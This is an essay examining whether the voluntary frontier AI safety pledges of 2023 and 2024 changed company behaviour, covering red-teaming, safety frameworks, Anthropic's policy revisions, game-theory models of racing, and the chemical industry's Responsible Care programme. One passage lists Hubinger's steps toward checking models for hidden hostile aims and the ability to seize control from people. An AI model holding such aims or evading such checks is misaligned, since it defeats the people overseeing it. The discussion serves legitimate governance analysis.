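# Did the voluntary frontier AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 work as their authors said they would?

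## The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Between July 2023 and May 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI systems made a series of public safety promises to governments. They made the first to the White House, and later ones in connection with a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies and at international summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul. All were voluntary commitments, or pledges, which carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. Companies that formally agree to a pledge are its signatories.

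The pledges mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was one. Such a model can draft a contract, debug software or answer questions about virology, and its developer cannot list in advance everything users will try with it. When the first companies signed, the United States had no law written for such models, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act.

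### The White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July those four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, agreed to eight commitments. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), comes down to this:

1. Red-team new models, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The areas to cover include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical machinery, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
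2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for instance through bug bounties.
5. Develop watermarks or similar techniques so that people can tell when sound or images come from AI.
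6. Publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and what they are fit for.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

The last two are so broad that almost any AI company could point to something it was doing. In the sixth, which is more definite, companies promised a document, usually called a model card or system card, that reports a model's abilities, its limits and the safety tests it went through. Signatories agreed to include the evaluations they had run (leaving out details of dangerous capabilities where publication would be irresponsible), weaknesses that bear on proper use, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment set no deadline, so a company that releases a model in March and publishes the card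 in June has arguably kept the promise as written.

The companies undertook the commitments "immediately" and intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In the July announcement, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration undertook to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" while it worked on an executive order and legislation. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a key design flaw was that no one set up a way to monitor these public promises or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

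Ee and O'Brien (2023) noticed a second gap within weeks, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The companies promised to test their models but not to do anything in particular with the results. No result would oblige a signatory to delay a release, so it could red-team a model, find something alarming, describe it in the model card and release the model anyway without breaking its word. The text also left open whether outside experts would see the final version of a model or an earlier one. Nor did the companies agree on when it is acceptable to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, with Meta differing from most of the others.

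Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after the launch of Apple Intelligence. Several of the later signatories mainly sold software or chips, or supplied data, and had no model that could compete with GPT-4, so the wording of the commitments fit them poorly.

In July the promises about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model would have to beat. The promises therefore covered nothing already on the market, and a company well behind the leaders could sign and never build a model they covered. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares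 new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

Five of the eight commitments depend on the clause: red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and model cards. Suppose a company whose best model is far weaker than GPT-4 builds a better one that is still weaker than GPT-4. The company would have to publish a model card for the new model under the September wording, but not under the July wording.

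In some cases, the July clause is stricter than the September one. Suppose a leading laboratory keeps its strongest model in-house and releases a weaker version that still outperforms every model already released. The July wording covers this release because the comparison is with models that companies have released, but the September wording does not, because the laboratory has already produced a stronger model.

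The word "current" in the July clause is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the clause covers practically every flagship model of the following years. If it refers to the time of each new release, the clause covers only a model that beats all others, and even a strong runner-up is exempt. The two texts also leave unclear whether the first seven companies moved to the September wording. Whether a given release broke the pledge can depend on how these questions are answered.

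The White House softened other passages in September. It limited the promises on red-teaming and information sharing to what was consistent with privacy law, regulation and companies' contracts, and it applied the list of dangers to test for only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The relevance condition is reasonable for a firm that sells photo-editing tools, but it also gave every new signatory more room to decide that a test did not apply.

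### The G7 code of conduct

On 30 October 2023 the G7 governments published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the result of talks begun that year under Japan's presidency. Much of its list of eleven actions overlaps with the White House list, including red-teaming, transparency reports, information sharing, security for model weights, watermarks, research on risks, and the use of AI to address the world's great problems. The G7 also added measures that the White House list lacked or barely mentioned. Developers should monitor for misuse and incidents after release, publish their risk management policies, help to write international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they feed their models.

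The code is looser than the White House pledge in that the G7 offered it as "voluntary guidance" that organisations "may endorse", with no list of signatories and no deadline. A company took part by announcing that it did. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* (2023), for example, is a short statement of support that describes the code as building on what the company had already promised in Washington. The G7 also wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but it set no level at which a risk becomes substantial and named no one to decide, so it is hard to see how a company could be caught breaching this rule.

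The G7 went a little further than the White House on checking compliance. Its members promised to work on monitoring tools, and fifteen months later, in February 2025, the OECD, the economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire that follows the eleven actions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports. Companies fill in the questionnaire themselves, though, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* reports that the OECD stressed that appearing on its list is neither an endorsement nor a certification. The reports help a researcher compare what companies claim to do, but are much less useful for finding out whether they do it.

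### Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Companies made two contributions, one much more definite than the other.

One was a set of company safety policies. In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had asked leading developers to set these out before the summit, and on 27 October six did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's collection, also includes a policy from Inflection. The request covered nine areas. Most overlapped with the White House list, but two were newer: controls on training data and "responsible capability scaling".

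Most of what came later developed from that last phrase. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) explained it as a plan that a company makes ahead of time. The company decides which risks it will watch for, whom it will tell when they appear, and how dangerous a model's capabilities must become before it slows or pauses work until its safeguards improve. The White House commitments had lacked such a decision rule. But the government had asked companies only to describe their policies, so a company could fully meet the request by describing what it already did. The government also said that its own paper on good practice was not policy that anyone had to enact.

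The summit's other contribution was a statement on testing by governments. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed it on the second day, together with the seven original White House signatories, Mistral AI of France and Elon Musk's xAI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called it a "historic agreement". He argued in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that only the companies had tested new models until then, and that they should not assess their own work. He said governments would now work with them to test models before and after release, led by Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

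The statement is much weaker than that. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and "acknowledged" that such tests should take place before and after deployment. No company promised to hand over a particular model, or any model by a particular date. The statement doesn't specify how much access testers should get, how long they should have, or what happens if they find something bad. The institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for models due out in 2024, so the British side at least had a timetable. Journalists soon wrote as if the companies had agreed to give the institute access before release. If they did, the terms are not in the published statement, so outsiders have very little they can use to check whether a company kept its word on testing.

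### Seoul

The last and most demanding pledge was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to on 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit that Britain and South Korea co-hosted. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, just before the deadline: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025) found their names in an update to the British government's web page.

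The signatories reaffirmed the eight White House items, nearly word for word, as current best practice. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from a company's models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework.

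The central part of a safety framework is the danger threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the company must apply stronger safeguards or stop. In the Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". For example, a threshold might be that a model gives a person with no scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The company must monitor how close its models are to that threshold and work out in advance which protections would reduce the risk. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no protection is good enough.

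That final promise is a pause commitment, and the White House text, the G7 code and the Bletchley statement contain nothing comparable. It covers development as well as release, so on a plain reading a company might have to abandon a model during training. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed one and whether the safeguards suffice. It may also change its approach later, provided it makes the change public and gives reasons. A company that set its thresholds very high could therefore keep the Seoul pledge without ever having to stop developing or releasing a model.

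The Seoul pledge also gives companies discretion over how outsiders can check their compliance. Signatories promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also promised to share more with governments in private, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their risks and their adherence to their frameworks. No government or institute was assigned to read the frameworks and rule on them. Unlike its predecessors, however, the Seoul pledge named a document and set a deadline for it, so anyone can look up whether a company published a framework by February 2025.

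The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. This includes models that only equal the most advanced, whereas the White House's July clause covered only models that surpassed them. A company whose models trail the most advanced can fairly say that it has no frontier model to assess, although it still promised to publish a framework.

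### Keeping a pledge and being changed by it

Compliance means doing what a pledge requires, for whatever reason, and it can be measured if the pledge has a text and a due date. The people who wrote the pledges also expected them to change behaviour through some mechanism, that is, a chain of causes running from the pledge to what a company does. For example, a safety team might use the public deadline to win an argument with its managers, or a company might fear the headlines if it alone had published nothing. Companies could comply fully even if no such mechanism worked.

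METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks by December 2025, out of twenty Seoul signatories, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI is on the list, so it complied. But the Seoul pledge of 2024 cannot have caused OpenAI to adopt its Preparedness Framework, which it had done in 2023, as one of its vice-presidents pointed out in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The British government knew this and announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

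The dates rule out only the simplest causal explanation. The Seoul pledge may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop its framework later, or influenced how the company revised it. Earlier pressure from governments, including the British request of September 2023, may have contributed to the original framework. A company that missed the deadline may also have done more than it would have without signing. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the company was planning before the pledge, which is seldom public.

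The same doubt applied to the White House commitments from the start. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news report on the July 2023 announcement, said the companies "may already be following" most of them. Wang and colleagues later proposed that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they had done about each commitment and whether the commitment had changed what they did. None of the pledges of 2023 and 2024 required such a report.

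## How the authors expected the pledges to work

The Biden administration chose voluntary commitments partly because officials feared regulation would move too slowly for the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). In June 2023 Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said that companies were working out commitments with the administration. He later told Axios (2023) that the government had learned from its experience with social media that it had to move fast rather than chase the technology.

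The officials who spoke in public said that legislation would still be needed. Zients said in the same interview that Congress would have to give the government experts and the authority to hold companies to account, and "to hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the president called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but said that managing the risk would take new laws, regulations and oversight. By September the White House was calling the commitments "an important bridge to government action", in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The pledges therefore had to improve what companies did for a few years and make it easier to write the law that would replace them.

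Companies faced no penalty for breaking the pledges, but the administration expected them to behave better in the meantime largely because they already had reasons to. In the July text, the White House described thorough red-teaming as essential for building successful products, public confidence and national security. It asked companies to guard unreleased weights as they would their most valuable trade secrets. If that reasoning is right, companies would have done much of this without a pledge.

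The case for the pledges also relied on people outside the companies. Users were supposed to learn what a model could and could not do, and Biden spoke of letting them make informed decisions. Independent experts would join the red-teaming. An official quoted in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) expected other companies to see that "they also have an obligation" to meet the same standards, and perhaps to sign. Zients promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, but the administration did not outline how.

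Outside commentators suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might be able to enforce the pledges. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments are a Game Changer* pointed out that the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include companies that break a public promise. The White House didn't mention the agency in the text of the commitments.

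The companies mostly presented the pledges as a beginning. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, called them "a springboard and catalyst for doing more", as VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* reported. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, said in the company's *Moving AI governance forward* that the commitments gave lawmakers considering new rules "specific and concrete practices" to work with.

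British ministers made a slightly different case. Sunak, who had argued for government testing at Bletchley Park, said at Seoul that the new commitments would bring "transparency and accountability" to companies' plans and set a precedent for global standards. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that when the publication asked his government when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson said the agreements "speak for themselves" and repeated the point about precedent. Standards are a vaguer goal than legislation, and a government that promises only standards can claim success without passing a law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading a report on AI risks for the summit governments, said more bluntly that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the pledge.

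### The case for safety frameworks

Governments said little about what would happen inside a company. The people who designed safety frameworks said much more, starting with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, argued that people already alarmed about AI and people who thought it too early to worry could support the same rule, because it restricts a company only when tests find a dangerous capability. If the tests are accurate enough, METR wrote, "we should expect to halt AI development" where such capabilities appear and to continue it otherwise.

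METR also expected a framework to help a company choose what to work on. A list of the protections that the next model will need helps a manager decide whether to hire security engineers or alignment researchers in a way that a general resolution to be careful doesn't. Voluntary policies could also provide a "testbed" for methods that regulators might later require, according to *ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies*.

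That same month, Anthropic became the first major AI company to adopt such a policy. Anthropic (2023) called it a public commitment that would establish "clear expectations and accountability". The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could give real help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. Anthropic said it would have to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, and that this "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues". Researchers who wanted to train a bigger model would therefore have a reason to care whether security work was on schedule.

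*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) describe how this worked in practice. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, advised other companies to turn the policy into product and research requirements, and to make staff expect that missing a safety deadline would delay training and launches. He said several teams at Anthropic had already needed to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 requirements in time. He had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his own time on the policy for three months, which he thought showed employees that the leadership meant it. The policy was a formal directive of the board, and a compliance officer would report to an outside panel with no financial stake in the company.

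He called such policies a prototype for regulation and hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company's higher safety standard pushes its rivals to match it. Anthropic expressed the same hope in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British government's request for safety policies.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped to draft the policy, set out the longest chain of steps in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023):

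1. Companies promise to stop building larger models when tests find certain capabilities, and to resume only once they have met safety targets.
2. Governments see these policies working and turn them into binding regulation.
3. Researchers learn to examine the inside of a model well enough to rule out hidden hostile aims.
4. Governments make that examination compulsory for any model that might be able to seize control from people.
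5. A company whose model fails has to stop and put its resources into understanding the model.

Hubinger called this one way things could go well, but said he did not necessarily expect it. He thought companies would agree to it because the strictest rules applied only to future models, and people give up future profits more readily than present ones. He also thought voluntary promises had historically been among the best ways to shape regulation. He reasoned that if 80 per cent of companies have accepted a standard and the rest are going ahead without it, a government can easily see what to do.

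The chain depends on the second step, as Hubinger later insisted. In early 2025 a reader commented that the title was misleading, because voluntary policies alone were unlikely to make a company pause until its models were reasonably safe. The reader no longer saw a likely path to the 80 per cent, or to durable American regulation, before very powerful systems arrived. Hubinger replied that he had included government action from the start. The text supports him, but a company that adopted such a policy in 2023 could easily leave readers thinking it had promised to stop whether or not a government acted.

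### Anthropic's account in 2026

Anthropic (2026) listed four mechanisms when it replaced its policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause on its own. It had hoped that the policy would:

- act as an "internal forcing function", making staff treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching a model;
- start a race to the top, so that similar policies would become an industry standard or inform laws;
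- create more agreement about risk, because when a model crossed a threshold Anthropic would use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act;
- lead in time to joint action with governments on safeguards that no company could manage alone, such as defences against misuse by hostile states.

The account was written two and a half years later to explain a retreat, so it could easily make people's earlier thinking look better than it was. Amodei's speech at Bletchley is good evidence that the first two items are accurate, because he made both claims there. He didn't claim that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies, or that governments would help with safeguards beyond Anthropic's reach. Anthropic may well have believed these things in 2023, but the evidence is weaker.

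Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023, later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 revision. He remembers three goals. Companies would hurry to finish protections they had publicly called necessary, since falling short would be embarrassing. Regulators would be able to copy practices that companies had already tested. The work would also bring people closer to agreement on what the risks were and what might reduce them. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

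That last point is hard to reconcile with what outsiders read in 2023. METR wrote that it expected halts, and Anthropic wrote that it would have to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky's best evidence is that METR's original proposal suggested a competitor clause, which would let a company relax a safeguard if a rival had gone ahead without it. A company using the clause would have to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firm promise to stop.

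The disagreement changes what counts as failure. If the framework was supposed to halt dangerous projects, it would have failed if a company reached its threshold without the required safeguards and carried on. On Karnofsky's version, the framework might still have succeeded in that case, provided that embarrassment had made the company build better safeguards than it otherwise would have. This second standard is much easier to meet and much harder for an outsider to check.

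Anthropic judged that two of its four mechanisms had largely worked. It said the policy had led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also gave its policy partial credit for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The other two had mostly disappointed Anthropic. Thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models came to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were also poor evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but it had little evidence to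 persuade anyone else.

Governments had also moved slowly, especially the US government, which had shifted its emphasis to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that rising AI capabilities would persuade officials to act, but concluded that this was "not something that is happening organically". It also appeared that one company alone might not be able to provide the protections Anthropic had in mind for later models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

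These two failures made each other worse. Anthropic needed government help most at the higher thresholds, but its case for that help depended on evidence that the thresholds did not provide. The successes rest partly on Anthropic's judgment of its own motives, which outsiders cannot easily test.

Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed the thresholds for the higher levels, because finding that one had would have forced Anthropic into a damaging slowdown. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He now believes that an ambitious public goal speeds up work if it is achievable, but can distort the risk assessment if it isn't.

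### Six mechanisms and what would count against them

Together, the authors' claims describe six ways a pledge might change what a company does. The first four hopes on Anthropic's list concern, in order, internal pressure (described below), peer pressure, a demanding kind of information sharing, and law. The White House and the British government added disclosure and outside testing.

| Mechanism | Who claimed it in 2023 or 2024 | What people added later, or from outside |
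|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | White House; Sunak at Seoul; Anthropic | |
| Peer pressure | A White House official; Anthropic; Amodei | Karnofsky, 2026: companies will compete over visible good practice more than over the wording of policies |
| Internal pressure from thresholds | METR; Anthropic; Amodei | Karnofsky, 2026: embarrassment does the work, without a firm promise to halt |
| Outside testing | White House; Sunak at Bletchley | |
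| Information sharing | White House | Ee and O'Brien, 2023: official approval may calm fears about antitrust law. Anthropic, 2026: a crossed threshold would serve as evidence to persuade others |
| A model for law | White House; OpenAI; METR; Amodei; Hubinger | Tech Policy Press: existing FTC powers could already back the promises. Anthropic, 2026: governments would help with safeguards too hard for one company |

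Under disclosure, a company tests a model and publishes what it finds. Customers, researchers and officials read the report and compare it with those of rivals. Managers expect this, so they fix weaknesses before release to avoid having to describe them in public. The White House spelled out only the benefit to users, who would understand the model better. If managers don't respond this way, people get a better description of the model, but the model is no safer. If companies that published late or thin reports lost neither customers nor standing with officials, that would be evidence against this mechanism.

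Peer pressure starts when one company adopts a safeguard and employees, customers and governments ask its rivals why they have not. The rivals match it to avoid looking careless, and the first company gains a reputation worth protecting. A long list of signatories is weak evidence that this is happening, because signing takes little effort. If a company dropped a safeguard because its rivals had never adopted it, that would be strong evidence that peer pressure was weakening safeguards instead.

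The internal version of this pressure doesn't depend on rivals. A company states in advance which capability will require which safeguard. Managers then put the safeguard into the schedule, because a delay there now delays the model. An engineer who needs help from another department can point to a board-approved policy, and the work gets done sooner. The pressure is tested when a model is close to the capability threshold and the safeguard isn't ready. It has failed if the company then loosens the threshold or the required safeguard and keeps the release date.

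Outside testing matters only if a developer hands over a model while there is still time to change it. Testers who know more about weapons or hacking than the company's staff, and who gain nothing from the launch, would then find a danger that the staff missed, and the company would fix it or postpone the release. It would count against this mechanism if testers reported a serious flaw before release and the company launched on the planned day without fixing it.

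Under the information-sharing pledge, a company that discovers a trick for getting past its safeguards reports it to the others through a common forum, and they block it before anyone uses it against them. Companies can also warn governments about a new capability in the same way. Ee and O'Brien noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the White House announcement. The companies were presumably preparing it before then, so its existence is weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. It would be evidence against the mechanism if a trick that one signatory had known about for months still worked on another's models.

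For Anthropic's thresholds to work as it hoped, shared information has to persuade its recipients as well as inform them. Another company can quickly test whether a trick works on its own model, but it has no comparably quick way to check whether a rival's model would help someone make a weapon.

The last mechanism is that the pledges make legislation easier. Some companies try a practice and find that they can afford it. Lawmakers then write it into statute with less guesswork and less resistance from industry, and the law also binds companies that never volunteered. Evidence for this would be a law that contains the pledges' content and some sign that its drafters took it from them, since a legislature might have reached the same rule on its own. The pledges could also hinder legislation. Ee and O'Brien could not tell in 2023 whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker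 to regulation". If lawmakers turned down a bill because companies had already promised to do what it required, that would be evidence that the pledges had blocked regulation.

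## Why sceptics expected the pledges to fail

Critics from both ends of American politics dismissed the White House commitments within days. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, predicted that "everything will continue on essentially as normal", according to Tampa Free Press' *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed*. Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines* said much of the list was vague and the companies were already doing a lot of it. On this view, the pledges could fail even if the companies made them honestly, because most were easy to keep and competition would gradually weaken the more demanding ones.

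### Promises too vague to break

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the text was vague because the companies would accept nothing more specific. A government that cannot compel companies to sign has to write something that the least willing one will sign. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at Berkeley, added that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded".

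For example, the companies promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, but the text didn't specify which flaws had to count. A company could pay for reports of a hole in its login page, pay nothing for a trick that makes its model help with a weapon, and still claim to have a bug bounty programme. A year later, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a bounty that excluded many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment".

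Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to score the signatories. They could not tell from the text whether a company had done enough, so they had to turn the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions of their own. A company that scores badly can therefore reply that it never promised to meet the researchers' criteria.

The argument is weaker for promises to publish something, such as a model card or a safety framework.

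### No one to check

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a three-part test of accountability from political theory. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, some competent body must be able to make the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The White House commitments partly met the first condition, through model cards, but did nothing about the other two. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, including American regulation of medical devices, and judged that the voluntary commitments had the weakest design. The ranking is one analyst's judgment, but readers can see the gaps in the pledges themselves.

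Companies also gave outsiders little information. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, told Transformer that when companies say they have red-teamed a model thoroughly, outsiders don't know what they tested for or what they found. An academic quoted in Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge* had already called for auditors from outside the industry. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that some safeguards still rely on companies' attestations, which mean little unless a trusted third party verifies them.

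The best reply to the sceptics is that the pledges had some legal force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* pointed out that American states have nearly identical powers, and that the promises to test models and report their limits were specific enough to act on immediately. This answers the charge that a company could break its word with impunity. But the threat of legal action is a poor substitute for regular checks, because an agency needs a reason to investigate, and the evidence of a skipped test is usually inside the company.

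### What competition does to an expensive promise

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both sat on OpenAI's board, had hoped that the company's unusual structure would be a model for others. In the month of the Seoul summit, they concluded in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

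The theory behind this is older than the pledges. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, three researchers then at OpenAI, described how companies that would all prefer a careful industry can still end up with a careless one. Suppose companies A and B each promise two months of safety testing before a release. Testing costs money and time, and whoever releases first wins customers. With invented numbers for what each outcome is worth to each company:

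| | B keeps the promise | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A skips the tests | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 8 by skipping the tests and 6 by running them. If B skips, A gets 3 by skipping and 1 by testing. A does better by skipping either way, and so does B, so they end up with 3 each when both could have had 6. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will keep the promise still gains by breaking its own.

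Now suppose that a company caught skipping the tests loses 4, through lost customers, a fine or an angry government. If its rival tests, the company gets 4 from skipping, down from 8, and 6 from testing. If its rival skips, it gets −1 from skipping and 1 from testing. Each company does better by testing whatever its rival does, so both keep the promise.

The penalty deters companies only if people notice the breach. In this example, skipping gains a company 2 whatever the other does, so the expected penalty has to be more than 2. If the penalty is 4 but outsiders catch only one breach in four, the expected penalty is 1 and both companies go back to skipping. Vague wording has the same effect as poor monitoring, since a company that can plausibly deny a breach faces little penalty. The sceptics' complaints about wording and checking therefore greatly strengthen the argument about competition.

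The game looks more hopeful if customers dislike careless companies. Suppose they dislike them enough that being the only one to skip testing is worth 5 instead of 8, with the rest of the table unchanged. A company then prefers to test if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will test too. A public pledge could help, even with no penalty for breaking it, provided it makes rivals believe each other.

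Askell and colleagues also qualified the pessimistic case. They assumed that being first is very valuable, which isn't always true, and they mostly treated companies as caring only about profit, though they did not believe this. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and have reason to fear retaliation. Drug companies race too without abandoning safety, most plausibly because failures bring regulatory penalties, liability and lost customers.

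*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between developers who can choose whether to sign a safety agreement. Some sign and comply, some sign and cheat, and others refuse to sign and take risks openly. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. An agreement takes effect only if both sides accept it, and either the other developer or an outside institution can punish a cheat by slowing its development.

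Punishing developers who signed a safety agreement and then broke it worked well in the simulations. More developers acted safely when safety was best for everyone but each could gain by skipping it. When the risk was low, developers could decline to sign and innovate without being punished, whereas a blanket penalty on risk-taking would have punished them. But when punishing a violator harmed the punisher as much as the violator, developers who signed the agreement and ignored it could survive.

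The paper therefore defends voluntary promises but supports the sceptics' doubts about these pledges. In its model, parties join an agreement voluntarily and face a penalty if they break it. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 were also voluntary, but nobody had settled what would happen to anyone who broke them. The model also depends on someone being able to tell who cheated.

### Credit that takes the place of law

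Bender thought the White House, facing a divided Congress, wanted to "look like they're doing something". Denton expected a "victory lap". A pledge gives officials an achievement to announce and companies something to show worried legislators, which can make a new law seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that a company can create an "illusion" of significant action by making a public promise, even if it has changed nothing. EPIC (2023) called for enforceable rules as well on the day of the announcement.

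This argument is in slight tension with the others. If everyone can see that a pledge is toothless, it shouldn't reassure anyone, so it does harm only if legislators or the public trust it more than the sceptics do. That is quite possible, since legislators are busy. Lawfare reported that companies later argued for self-regulation when they opposed a California bill, though self-regulation is broader than these pledges.

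### What happened in other industries

The chemical industry tried something similar after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, with ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and when the best-known study was done, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

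King and Lenox published that study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They used emissions reports required by American law, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Then they tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than non-members.

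Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, did not improve faster than non-members. They started out polluting more than was typical for their line of business, and in King and Lenox's simpler models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to make them better. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could have credited the programme for its own falling emissions, but the comparison with non-members undermines that claim.

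King and Lenox suggested that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Because every member gets the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one. After an accident, a careless member can also say it was following accepted practice.

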